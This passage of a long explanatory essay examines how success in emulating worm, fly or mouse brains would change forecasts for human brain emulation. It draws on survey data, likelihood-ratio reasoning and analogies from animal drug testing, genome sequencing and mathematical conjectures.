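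For mammals, the most important data come from MICrONS, a project that mapped a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that the researchers recorded about 76,000 neurons over 14 sessions while the mouse watched videos on a treadmill. They then sliced and imaged the same piece of brain and found more than 500 million synapses. Andreas Tolias, one of the project's leaders, said the experiment was unique in combining "both the structure and the function" (Princeton University, 2025).

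*Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* uses recordings of this kind to train an artificial neural network. The network's central part was trained on recordings from eight mice watching films. When the researchers kept that part fixed and retrained only the parts around it, the network predicted a mouse's neural activity better than a network trained on that mouse alone. But in the terms used earlier, the network is a simulation of the cortex and not an emulation. It learned from activity, whereas someone emulating a whole mouse or human brain would have to start from structure.

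### The level of biological detail

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) argues that researchers must learn which structures are essential, and how much each kind of data improves a model, before they move on from smaller brains to mammals. Details that may be essential include ion channels, direct electrical links between cells, hormones and glia, the brain's non-neuronal support cells. The 2021 commentary *In Silico* warns that a model built on wiring alone may be severely limited, because ion channels, electrical links and chemical signals can all change what a circuit does.

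What researchers learn about which biological details a worm model needs may not carry over to humans. If they removed some molecule from the model and the model still behaved like a worm, they would know only that worms can do without that molecule. A detail that worms do need could also be unimportant in people. Chemical signals outside synapses, for example, may matter more in a body as tiny as a worm's than in a human brain.

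Mice are a much better guide. Their neurons communicate mainly by spikes, and their brains have a cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, as ours do. But Wildenberg and colleagues found in 2020 that neurons in a macaque's cortex receive only a fifth to a half as many synaptic inputs as those in a mouse's. Mice also rely little on vision, and a person who saw as poorly would be legally blind. This matters because so much of the mouse data comes from the visual cortex.

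### Plasticity over hours and days

Brains change at several speeds. A synapse can become stronger or weaker for a few seconds after use, and other changes in strength develop over minutes or hours. Neurons grow new synapses and remove old ones over days and weeks. Nearly all current models leave out the slower changes, so they may behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

The rules of learning may be the most uncertain part of the problem. Researchers would like to see a synapse in fine detail at the start and end of a day in which the animal behaves normally, to learn how the synapse changes. But the methods that show whole circuits in such detail work only on dead tissue, so they provide one snapshot per brain. Researchers can watch synapses change in cells kept alive in a dish, but the rules they find under artificial stimulation may not hold in a living animal.

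Small errors in these rules could have large effects. People who lose a lot of brain tissue through injury can often still think and speak, which suggests that moment-to-moment thinking tolerates some damage. Learning seems more delicate. Benzodiazepine sedatives and lack of sleep both impair memory formation. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might start as a recognisable copy of someone and drift, over days or weeks, into a person with different moods and habits.

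However, researchers may need to solve this problem only once. People probably differ much more in their wiring than in the rules for how their synapses change, so rules worked out for one brain could apply to others. Species also share some of the machinery. The receiving side of a worm's synapses has about half as many kinds of protein as a mammal's.

Whether a worm or fly emulation would test the learning rules depends on what people agree to call an emulation. In the online summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues list five requirements for a minimal brain emulation, and plasticity isn't one of them. A team could meet that definition with an emulated worm that never learns. If people insisted on learning, the fly would be a reasonable test, because male flies remember being rejected by females and researchers have recorded a few neurons in the same fly at intervals for a week.

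A mouse would be a better test because it can learn a route and use it weeks later. Researchers can also observe a mouse's brain through a glass window in its skull for at least 11 weeks. But an emulation that stayed accurate for a mouse's natural lifespan would have run for only two or three years, while a human emulation might have to stay accurate for decades.

### Scanning and proofreading

After imaging a brain, researchers use software to trace each neuron through millions of pictures. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together, and people have to find and correct these errors. This proofreading has been the most expensive part of mapping a brain. It takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is much larger and has more branches.

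The original worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and recent maps of small brains have cost about $100 per neuron. Max Schons, the report's project leader, estimates in an Asimov Press essay that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the total cost per neuron would have to be about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

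Costs are falling fast. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years, with $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks it could take about five years and $100 million. He points to three advances:

- a gel that swells tissue to many times its size, so that ordinary light microscopes can show its synapses
- protein "barcodes" that give each neuron its own combination of colours
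- PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google Research that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80

If PATHFINDER cut the cost of proofreading a mouse neuron by the same proportion, the cost would fall from $1,000 to $12.50. That is close to the target for a mouse but more than a thousand times the target for a human. Schons estimates that the first human map would cost roughly $100 billion at current equipment prices.

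Most of this work remains to be done. By January 2025, researchers had proofread about 1,700 axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, in the MICrONS sample, which contains about 120,000 neurons. In the largest human sample, also about a cubic millimetre, they had fully proofread 104 of 16,000 cells. The BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* describes a follow-up programme that aims for a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain but only a lower-resolution map of the human brain. Forrest Collman, who worked on MICrONS, said that a human map feels "outside the range of what is possible" at present (Zimmer, 2025).

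A worm or fly emulation would add almost no evidence that a human brain can be scanned and traced, since people mapped worm and fly brains years ago. A mouse emulation would show that a mammal's whole brain can be scanned and traced, but not that anyone could afford to do it on a human scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that 40 to 50 of today's fastest electron microscopes could image a mouse brain in five years, while a human brain would need about 30,000 microscopes for a decade.

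Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that later found it had missed an important molecule could not go back for it. Before scanning a person, any careful team would want to put at least one mouse through the whole process, to check that it had collected everything the model needed. Human emulation would therefore probably succeed only after mouse emulation had.

### Computing

A gaming computer can run a simple model of the fly's whole brain. According to Asimov Press, simulating a mouse brain with the simplest kind of model neuron would take about 20 high-end graphics processors, and a human brain would take about 20,000. Moving data between processors limits speed more than arithmetic does.

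Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 processors, taking roughly two hours for each minute of brain activity. They estimated the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells, so the simulation was not an emulation. But it showed that computers can handle that many simple neurons, and no one had to emulate a smaller brain first. A mouse emulation would help mainly by showing how complex each simulated neuron has to be, since greater complexity could multiply the computing needed for a human emulation.

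### Checking that the result is right

The Fudan simulation also shows how hard it will be to check a human emulation. Lu and colleagues built the simulation and adjusted it until its activity resembled brain scans of a person looking at pictures. The two correlated well (0.75 across the cortex), even though the connections between individual neurons were guesses. An accurate model would presumably match such scans too, so researchers can hardly use the match to distinguish an accurate model from an inaccurate one.

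More detailed models have the same weakness. The Blue Brain Project simulated 4.2 million neurons from a young rat's cortex and reproduced several laboratory experiments. Its critics argued that many different combinations of cells and synapses can produce similar activity, so reproducing the experiments didn't show that the project had found the right combination.

In flies and worms, researchers can rule out wrong models by switching chosen neurons on or off and comparing the results with the models' predictions. They can also do this in many parts of a mouse's brain, but not in living people, for ethical and practical reasons. However, a person can answer questions. If someone's emulation described events that nobody else knew about, and relatives later confirmed them from letters or photographs, that would be strong evidence that the scan had captured real memories.

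That test needs an emulation of a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will combine data from many brains. Nobody could check such an emulation's childhood memories against a real childhood. People would have to trust it mainly because the same methods had worked in animals, where they could check the details. Success with a mouse would therefore affect both the chance that somebody builds a human emulation and how confident people could be that it had succeeded.

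### What neuroscientists expect

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed neuroscientists about several of these obstacles between August and October 2024. They invited people who had published on the physical basis of memory, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses responded (12.1 per cent). They also invited people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference, and 279 of 3,830 responded (7.3 per cent). Of the 312 respondents, 230 completed the survey.

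With response rates this low, the respondents may differ from neuroscientists in general. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so emulation enthusiasts had no special reason to take part. But people who find the subject interesting were probably more likely to answer.

Two survey questions concern inferring function from structure. The first asked respondents to imagine a detailed map of one animal's preserved brain, along with recordings from other members of its species. The median respondent gave a 40 per cent probability that someone could in theory use these to create an emulation with the animal's long-term memories. The second question added recordings from that animal's own brain cells, made before it died, and the median rose to 62 per cent.

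The difference matters when choosing an animal because researchers can take such recordings from much of a worm's nervous system, but not from a whole mouse or human brain. If a success depended on these recordings, it would support the easier claim, but the harder one would remain uncertain.

Respondents disagreed widely, which the medians do not show. On the related question of how likely it was that a well-preserved brain would hold enough information for someone to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. The median was 30 per cent among specialists in memory and 50 per cent in the conference group, a gap that could be due to chance. Although 70.5 per cent agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in its connections and their strengths, there was no consensus on exactly which features a scan would have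 to capture.

Respondents also estimated, with 10, 50 and 90 per cent confidence, the year by which an emulation of each species would exist. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

### Why the dates are not conditional probabilities

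The median respondent expects a mouse emulation 60 years before a human one, but that gap doesn't show how much a mouse success would change anyone's estimate for a human. Two neuroscientists could give the same dates in the survey, with a 50 per cent chance of a mouse emulation by 2065 and a 50 per cent chance of a human one by 2125, and still disagree about how the two are related. The first thinks they are unrelated, and would stay at 50 per cent for the human after a mouse success. The second would go up to 80 per cent after a success and down to 20 per cent after a failure.

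The dates set an upper limit on how much success with a mouse could raise the probability of success with a human. Suppose one person held all the median views, with a 50 per cent chance of a mouse by 2065 and a 10 per cent chance of a human by 2075. For this person, the chance of a human by 2075, given a mouse by 2065, could be anywhere from zero to 20 per cent, so the mouse could at most double it. Even this limit is uncertain, because the median dates for the mouse and the human may have come from different people.

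Correlations between answers can't fill the gap either. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues found that people who thought memories could be decoded from a preserved brain also tended to think that the brain could be emulated without earlier recordings. The rank correlation was 0.52, where 1 means that respondents rank in the same order on both questions. People's own estimates for decoding memories correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with their guesses about what their colleagues would say.

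These figures come from comparing respondents with one another. If optimists gave early dates for every species and pessimists gave late ones, the dates for mice and humans would be strongly correlated, even if every respondent thought that success with a mouse would be no evidence about humans. To learn what people would conclude from a mouse emulation, researchers have to ask them for two probabilities of a human emulation, one if the mouse emulation succeeds and one if it fails.

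Schons comes closer to this, because he makes his forecast conditional on an earlier success. Writing in Asimov Press, he expects a well-validated emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these numbers optimistic and says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse emulation could take ten years longer and the human one 20 to 50 years longer.

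The survey's median date for a human is therefore more than 75 years later than Schons's. They differ partly because the survey defined an emulation as a copy that responds indistinguishably from the particular brain it is based on, while Schons means a generic human brain. He also assumes that small-brain emulation has succeeded and suggests how much money the later stages would take. The Allen Institute is closer to Schons, saying that human emulation might happen "in our lifetime".

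Schons forecasts a human emulation by the late 2040s if a small brain is emulated successfully. But even he doesn't say what he would expect if a well-funded attempt at the small brain failed. If his forecast would stay the same, he would have learned nothing from the small brain about when to expect a human emulation.

### Which success would change the forecast most

Suppose that human emulation depends on three claims, each with a 50 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others:

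- structure reveals function closely enough
- researchers can find the rules of learning
- people can scan and trace a very large brain at a price someone will pay

If all three are true, the project has an 80 per cent chance of overcoming everything else. Otherwise it fails. This makes the probability of a human emulation 10 per cent. The next table shows how success with each animal might change these numbers. Its figures are illustrative, but they follow the judgements in the table of obstacles.

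| Success with | Structure reveals function | Learning rules | Scanning at scale | Human emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Worm | 60% | 60% | 50% | 14% |
| Fly | 67% | 67% | 50% | 18% |
| Mouse | 90% | 80% | 80% | 46% |

A successful mouse emulation would raise the probability of a human emulation by far the most, because it would be evidence for all three claims at once. When a project needs several things to go right, certainty about one of them leaves the doubts about the others. Even if a worm emulation proved beyond doubt that structure reveals function, the probability of a human emulation would still be only 20 per cent.

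Someone who accepts these numbers must also think a mouse emulation is unlikely. Going from 10 to 46 per cent multiplies the probability by 4.6, which is possible only if a mouse emulation had less than a 22 per cent chance beforehand. A forecaster who was already fairly confident of a mouse emulation would learn much less from its success.

Researchers may not have to wait for a whole mouse to get some of this evidence. The MICrONS data already include both the structure and the recorded activity of many neurons. Researchers could hide some of the recordings, predict them from the structure alone, and compare the predictions with the recordings. Suppose accurate predictions were five times as likely if structure reveals function as if it doesn't. They would raise the probability that structure reveals function from 50 to 83 per cent and the probability of a human emulation from 10 to 17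 per cent, almost as much as a complete fly emulation would.

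## How often has success carried over in other fields?

Nobody has yet emulated a mouse, so there is no record of how often success with a small brain leads to success with a large one. In medicine, though, researchers have tested thousands of treatments in animals, and in many cases they also know what happened in people.

*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 122 reviews covering 367 treatments and 54 diseases. The table shows how far the treatments got, counting only those first tested in animals at least ten years earlier. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive the treatment.

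| Field | Treatments | Reached any human study | Reached a randomised trial | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 281 | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Heart and circulation, including stroke | 166 | 34% | 29% | 1% |
| Mental health | 16 | 50% | 31% | 0% |
| Cancer | 15 | 73% | 47% | 20% |
| Muscles, bones and joints | 13 | 100% | 62% | 15% |

Half of these treatments never reached a human study, so nobody knows whether they would have worked in people. The 95 per cent that were not approved therefore cannot all be counted as failures in people. Regulators approved about one in eight of the treatments that reached a randomised trial.

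Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that researchers had tested in animals, whatever the result, so the 5 per cent is also not quite the success rate of treatments that worked in animals. *The 5% Problem*, a 2026 survey of how researchers have used the figure, nevertheless describes it that way.

Animal success could be strong evidence even if the 5 per cent figure for treatments that worked in animals were right. If an untested compound has a 0.5 per cent chance of approval, a rise to 5 per cent is a tenfold increase. To measure how much animal success raises the chance, researchers would need to know how often treatments that fail in animals would succeed in people, but companies rarely try those in people. *Six decades of evidence*, a 2026 paper on why drugs fail, points out that the human outcomes of compounds dropped after animal tests remain unknown.

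### Why high agreement can go with few approvals

Ineichen and colleagues also report 86 per cent "concordance" between positive results in animals and people. For each of 62 much-studied treatments, they compared the share of clinical studies that were positive with the share of animal studies that were. On average, the clinical share was 86 per cent of the animal share. This does not mean that 86 per cent of the treatments that work in animals also work in people.

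Suppose 80 per cent of the animal studies and 70 per cent of the human studies are positive for each of ten drugs. The human rate is then about 88 per cent of the animal rate for every drug. But since all ten drugs have the same record in animals, the animal studies don't help us choose between them.

A positive study is also much easier to get than an approved drug. Ineichen and colleagues classed a study as positive if its authors concluded that the treatment had helped with any outcome, and many early human studies are small and have no control group. For the 62 treatments, the share of positive studies fell as the tests became stricter, from 79 per cent of animal studies to 62 per cent of human studies and 50 per cent of randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that weak designs make both animal studies and early human studies look better than they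 should.

If the people who measure a result know which animals received the drug, they may see an improvement even if the drug doesn't work. A positive result is then weak evidence that the drug works even in animals, much as a video of a walking fly is weak evidence about the model of its brain.

Other failures come from differences between the experiment and the clinic. Researchers have often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, though most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4. One cancer-killing virus shrank 80 to 100 per cent of tumours in animals but at most 24 per cent in people.

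### Does a clean animal test mean that a drug is safe?

Researchers have enough data on drug safety to estimate likelihood ratios, but disagree about what the ratios show. Monticello and colleagues (2017), in *Current nonclinical testing paradigm enables safe entry to First-In-Human clinical trials*, compared animal tests of 182 drugs with their first trials in people. The animal tests detected 48 per cent of the harmful effects that appeared in people (the *sensitivity*), and gave a clean result in 84 per cent of the cases where people were unharmed (the *specificity*). When the animal test was clean, the human result was clean 86 per cent of the time. Monticello and colleagues concluded that a clean animal test strongly predicts a clean result in people.

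The same figures imply that about 20 per cent of the drugs harmed people. A harmful result in animals is 3 times as likely (48 / 16) if the drug harms people as if it doesn't. Of the drugs with a harmful result in animals, 43 per cent harmed people, so the odds of harm after such a result are about 0.75. Dividing by 3 gives the odds before the test, 0.25, which is a probability of 20 per cent. The next table applies these rates to 1,000 comparisons.

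| | Harmful in people | Not harmful in people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful in animals | 96 | 128 | 224 |
| Clean in animals | 104 | 672 | 776 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A clean animal test is followed by a clean human result in 672 of 776 cases, or 87 per cent, which matches the reported figure apart from rounding. But calling every drug safe, regardless of the animal results, would be right 80 per cent of the time. A clean test has a likelihood ratio of 84 / 52, or about 1.6, in favour of safety.

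People should expect most of these tests to come back clean, so a clean result can't raise the probability of safety by much. It adds nearly 7 percentage points, while a harmful result subtracts 23. A clean result is still useful in practice because it cuts the risk to the first volunteers from 20 to 13 per cent.

Bailey, Thew and Balls (2013), in *An Analysis of the Use of Dogs in Predicting Human Toxicology*, reached a much harsher conclusion from records of 2,366 drugs. They calculated likelihood ratios for 436 kinds of harmful effect in dogs, and extended the work to other species in *An Analysis of the Use of Animal Models in Predicting Human Toxicology* (2014). The table gives their median ratios, and its last column shows how a clean test would change a 70 per cent chance that a drug is safe.

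| Animal | Ratio of a harmful result, for harm | Ratio of a clean result, for safety | Chance of safety after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 253 | 1.82 | 81% |
| Mouse | 203 | 1.39 | 76% |
| Rabbit | 101 | 1.12 | 72% |
| Dog | 28 | 1.10 | 72% |

*Predicting human drug toxicity and safety via animal tests* (2015), by the same team, found that even monkeys were no better. In *Recent efforts to elucidate the scientific validity of animal-based drug tests* (2019), Bailey and Balls calculated that if a drug has a 70 per cent chance of being safe, a clean test in monkeys raises that chance to only 70.4 per cent, and that the average for the five species is 74 per cent. They concluded that animal tests are not fit for purpose.

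The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. If a drug has a 70 per cent probability of being safe before testing, a clean test raises that to 79 per cent using the ratio of 1.6 from Monticello and colleagues' data, compared with 74 per cent in Bailey and Balls. Most of the contrast between "86 per cent" and "barely any evidence" comes from the base rate, because Monticello and colleagues reported the probability of safety after a clean test, while Bailey and Balls reported how much the test changed it.

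The remaining gap probably comes from what each team counted. Monticello and colleagues used broad categories, such as any effect on the nervous system, and looked only at first trials in people, which are short and involve few volunteers. Bailey and colleagues used many narrower categories and included side effects that people reported after the drugs went on sale. A rare human side effect that no dog study was large enough to detect would therefore count as a failure of dog studies to predict harm in people.

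This could explain why a harmful result in dogs can be such strong evidence when a clean one is so weak. If dogs showed 10 per cent of the harmful effects that people experience and only 0.36 per cent of those that people don't, the two ratios would be 28 and 1.11. Tests in dogs would then seldom give a false alarm, but they would miss nine out of ten of the harmful effects that people experience.

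### Missing drugs distort the ratios

Bailey and Balls prefer likelihood ratios because these, unlike the 86 per cent, don't depend on how common harmful drugs are. But the ratios do depend on which drugs reach people. If companies abandon three quarters of the drugs that harm animals, the top row of the 1,000 comparisons shrinks to 24 and 32, and the bottom row stays the same.

The likelihood ratio of a clean test falls from 1.6 to less than 1.2, and that of a test that shows harm rises from 3 to 4.1. The animal tests predict harm as well as before, but many of the harmful drugs they caught are now missing from the data. The probability of safety after a clean test is still 87 per cent, because all the drugs with clean tests are still in the data.

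Both datasets leave out drugs that were abandoned after animal tests. Bailey and colleagues included only drugs that had reached the market, and Monticello and colleagues included only drugs that companies later tested in people. Clean animal tests are therefore probably better evidence of safety than either set of ratios suggests, but measuring how much better would require giving the abandoned drugs to people.

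Each side also has a reason to prefer its own conclusion. Monticello and colleagues worked mostly for drug companies. Bailey and Thew worked for the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection, which campaigned against animal experiments. A charity that seeks to replace animals in medical research paid for their data. Understanding Animal Research, which defends animal experiments, cites the data from Bailey and colleagues as proof that animals mimic harmful human reactions. It can do so because the ratios for harmful results are high, but Bailey and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out rare effects lowers these ratios considerably.

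How well animal tests predict effects in people depends on what is being predicted, so no single ratio describes them. *A large-scale concordance study of toxicity findings across preclinical species and humans* (2026) gives ratios of 21 for mice and 10 for rats when the harmful effect is blood in the urine. But *Pre-clinical animal models are poor predictors of human toxicities* compared the side effects of 108 cancer drugs in animals and in first human trials, and found that the animal results did not accurately predict the human ones.

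### Giving animal data less weight when people respond differently

When statisticians plan a drug's first trial in people, they have to decide how far to trust the animal data. If they trust it completely, they may overlook a danger to the volunteers, but if they ignore it, they throw away useful information. One solution is a *robust mixture prior*, which combines a belief based on the animals with a vague belief that hardly favours any outcome:

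prior = w × (belief based on animals) + (1 − w) × (vague belief)

The weight w is the probability that the animal results apply to people. Once human results arrive, Bayes' rule updates both beliefs and w. It updates w by multiplying the odds on the animal-based belief by the likelihood ratio of the human results.

Suppose animal tests suggest that a certain dose will seriously harm about 10 per cent of patients, and statisticians treat this as equivalent to seeing 2 out of 20 patients harmed. A second, vague belief treats every risk from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and each belief starts with a weight of 50 per cent. Six patients then receive the dose.

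| Patients harmed | Weight on the animal data afterwards | Estimated risk, trusting the animals fully | Estimated risk, with the mixture | Estimated risk, ignoring the animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 6 | 80% | 8% | 9% | 13% |
| 1 of 6 | 68% | 12% | 16% | 25% |
| 3 of 6 | 15% | 19% | 45% | 50% |

If nobody is harmed, the human results agree with the animal data, so the mixture gives the animal data more weight than before. Harm to three patients had a probability of only 2.6 per cent under the animal-based belief, compared with 14.3 per cent under the vague belief. If three patients are harmed, the mixture therefore gives the animal data almost no weight, and the estimated risk is 45 per cent. A statistician who had trusted the animal data fully would estimate 19 per cent.

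The starting weight matters because early trials are small. If the animal data had started with a weight of 90 per cent, that weight would still be 62 per cent after three of the six patients were harmed, and the estimated risk would be 31 per cent.

A forecaster could treat worm results the same way, giving them some weight at first and then raising or lowering that weight as measurements of human brain tissue agree or disagree with them. This would be better than deciding once and for all whether worms are relevant to people.

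### When the same methods worked on a larger scale

In December 1998, laboratories in Cambridgeshire and St Louis published the first genome of any animal, the roundworm *C. elegans*. It had about 97 million letters of DNA. In 2003, an international project announced that it had finished sequencing the human genome, which is about 30 times as long.

The two laboratories sequenced the worm's genome as practice for the human genome. They cut the worm's DNA into overlapping pieces, worked out where each piece belonged and then read the letters. They later sequenced large parts of the human genome in much the same way. DNA has the same chemistry in worms and people, so nobody doubted that the method could read human DNA. The main doubts were about cost and about repeated stretches, which make up about half of the human genome and are hard to put in the right place.

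The worm's success can't have changed the forecast for the human genome much, because by 1998 the international project was already sequencing human DNA, and a new company, Celera, had announced that it would do the same. Celera's work on the fruit fly was a better test. The company planned to shred a whole genome at once and have computers reassemble it, and critics thought repeated sequences would defeat this method. Celera tried it on the fly first, published the result in 2000, and published a human genome the following year. Leaders of the international project argued that Celera had relied on their data, so it hadn't shown that its method could work alone on a human genome. Repeated sequences did hold both projects back, and about 8 per cent of the human genome remained unread until 2022.

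The Brain Preservation Foundation, which Hayworth helped set up, offered two prizes for preserving a mammal's whole brain well enough that its wiring could be traced with an electron microscope. The company 21st Century Medicine won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit's brain and the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig's. It used the same method for both. The company pumped a fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place, gradually added antifreeze, and cooled the brain to −135 °C without letting ice form.

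Before the company won the first prize with a rabbit, its researchers had already published good images from both rabbits and pigs in a 2015 paper. Anyone who had read that paper would have learned almost nothing about pigs from the rabbit prize, so the win gave them little new evidence that the company would win the second prize.

A human brain is more than ten times as heavy as a pig's, though size may not be the main obstacle. The company was able to start preserving its animals' brains under controlled conditions. But when a person dies in hospital, blood vessels in the brain may become blocked before preservation starts, and the chemicals then can't reach all of the tissue.

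In both the genome and the preservation cases, researchers applied the same procedure to more material. Scanning a mouse's brain and then a human one would be similar, so these cases are a reason to expect that scanning will carry over if people can afford it. They provide much less evidence about whether researchers could infer how a human brain works from its structure. Making that inference is more like predicting a drug's effect, because the correct answer may differ between species.

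### The Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, success with a simpler problem can make a harder conjecture more likely to be true and can provide a method for proving that conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is an example of both.

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, a function built from the whole numbers. The points where it equals zero determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. Riemann conjectured that all these points, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line. If so, the number of primes up to any given number stays very close to a known estimate.

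The simpler system replaces the whole numbers with curves over a *finite field*, a number system with finitely many elements, such as the remainders after division by 5. In that system the equation y² = x³ + x + 1 has eight solutions, and mathematicians add one "at infinity", which makes nine points. Each such curve has its own zeta function. If the analogue of Riemann's hypothesis is correct about where the zeros of that function lie, the number of points on this curve can differ from 6 by at most 2√5, or about 4.5, and the actual difference is 3.

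*Early History of the Riemann Hypothesis in Positive Characteristic* describes how mathematicians approached the analogue in steps. Emil Artin checked about 40 cases. In 1933 Helmut Hasse proved the analogue for all curves of the kind in the example, and André Weil then proved it for all curves. In 1974 Pierre Deligne proved a version for shapes of any dimension. Mathematicians long cited these results as support for the original hypothesis.

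The methods were harder to transfer than the belief. A later proof of Weil's result, by Sergei Stepanov, bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that has a zero of high *multiplicity* at each point. For example, (x − 3)² has a zero of multiplicity two at 3, because its derivative is zero there too. A function of degree 60 has at most 60 zeros, counted with multiplicity, so if it has a zero of multiplicity ten at each point, there can be at most six points.

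This argument depends on derivatives, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number. Deitmar wrote in *On the Riemann Hypothesis for function fields* that Weil's and Stepanov's methods "don't carry over" to the original setting.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas could work together. The proof adapts Stepanov's proof of the analogue, replacing multiplicity with a chain of *theta lifts*, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the chain needed for primes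 up to x has about √x lifts.

The proof also needed a great deal that the analogue didn't supply. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. It is about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that two independently written checking programs found no errors.

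After the harder problem was solved, related results followed quickly. Within about a day, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had turned a footnote in Alpöge's announcement into a new proof of Deligne's theorem. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reports in *数学界疯狂48小时！有限域黎曼猜想也被GPT-6 Astra攻克了* (2026) that the proof's core is less than six pages long, whereas Deligne's two papers total more than 150. Nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math's *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields* (2026) extended the method to many larger number systems, including the one formed by adding √2 to the fractions.

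People who took Weil's proof as evidence that the Riemann hypothesis was true, or that Weil's ideas would one day help to prove it, were right, but the proof took more than 80 years to follow. The analogue was also only part of the evidence. By 2026 computers had checked trillions of zeros and found all of them on the critical line, so most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis.

### The Poincaré conjecture

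The Poincaré conjecture proved true in the harder case as well as the easier ones, but the main methods from the easier cases didn't carry over. In 1904 Henri Poincaré asked whether a finite three-dimensional space without edges can always be stretched and bent into a sphere if every loop in it can shrink to a point. (The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, and the three-dimensional sphere is its counterpart one dimension up.) Mathematicians later posed a similar question for every higher dimension.

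The Poincaré conjecture proved easier in higher dimensions. Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and above in the early 1960s, Michael Freedman settled dimension four in 1982, and Grigori Perelman settled Poincaré's original three-dimensional question in papers he released in 2002 and 2003. Smale's approach needed enough room to slide two crossing discs apart, which five or more dimensions provide. Perelman used an equation that gradually smooths out a curved space, much as heat evens out along a metal bar. The number of dimensions was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and the number of neurons may be a similarly poor guide for brains.

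John Milnor had shown in 1956 that the conjecture is false in seven dimensions if the stretching and bending must be perfectly smooth. Smale's success therefore couldn't support this smooth version in every dimension, even though the two versions look similar.

### How selection distorts lists of examples

The sequencing of the worm genome and the preservation of a rabbit's brain are easy to remember because people went on to do the same with the human genome and a pig's brain. Simpler successes that weren't followed by harder ones are easier to forget. Suppose there have been 200 successes with simpler systems in science, and the harder success followed in 20 cases, or 10 per cent. If writers mention 80 per cent of those 20 and 5 per cent of the other 180, their examples will include 16 cases where success carried over and 9 where it didn't. A reader who counted these examples would put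 the rate at 64 per cent.

Critics can select cases the opposite way, by collecting failures such as stroke drugs and early machine translation. Mathematics has failures too. In 1933 Karol Borsuk asked whether any shape of limited size in n dimensions can be cut into n + 1 pieces, each with a smaller diameter than the original. The answer is yes in two and three dimensions, but in 1993 Jeff Kahn and Gil Kalai showed that the answer is no in 1,325 dimensions. Someone who lists only the Riemann and Poincaré cases will overestimate how reliably conjectures hold in harder settings.

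In drug research, the success rate depends heavily on how the cases are chosen. *Animal to human translation*, a 2019 review, describes a study that followed 51 animal experiments from their applications for ethical approval and found very little use in medicine within ten years. Another study in the review looked at highly cited animal experiments, about a third of which led to randomised trials. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that their sample is biased, because researchers may be more likely to review a field in which some treatments have already reached patients.

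The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (2026) followed treatments that had been tested in rodents for sudden injuries. Of the 83 drugs with enough data on outcomes in people, 3 (4 per cent) were clear successes. Regulators had approved another 29 for a different condition, and counting those would raise the rate to 39 per cent.

Even a complete list would not be enough to measure how much success with a simpler system should change the probability of success with a harder one. It would show how often the harder success follows the simpler one, but a likelihood ratio also requires knowing how often the simpler success occurs when the harder one never does. Nearly every large project that succeeded had smaller successes first, but so did many that failed. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to choose the projects before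 anyone knew the results, include those whose early stages failed, and follow them all to the end.

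## How well do people make such updates?

Forecasters who overlook the links between events can be too pessimistic or too confident. If success at one step makes the next more likely, forecasters who treat the steps as unrelated will underestimate the chance of reaching the final goal. They become too confident when they count several reports of the same success as separate evidence.

### Six stages of doom

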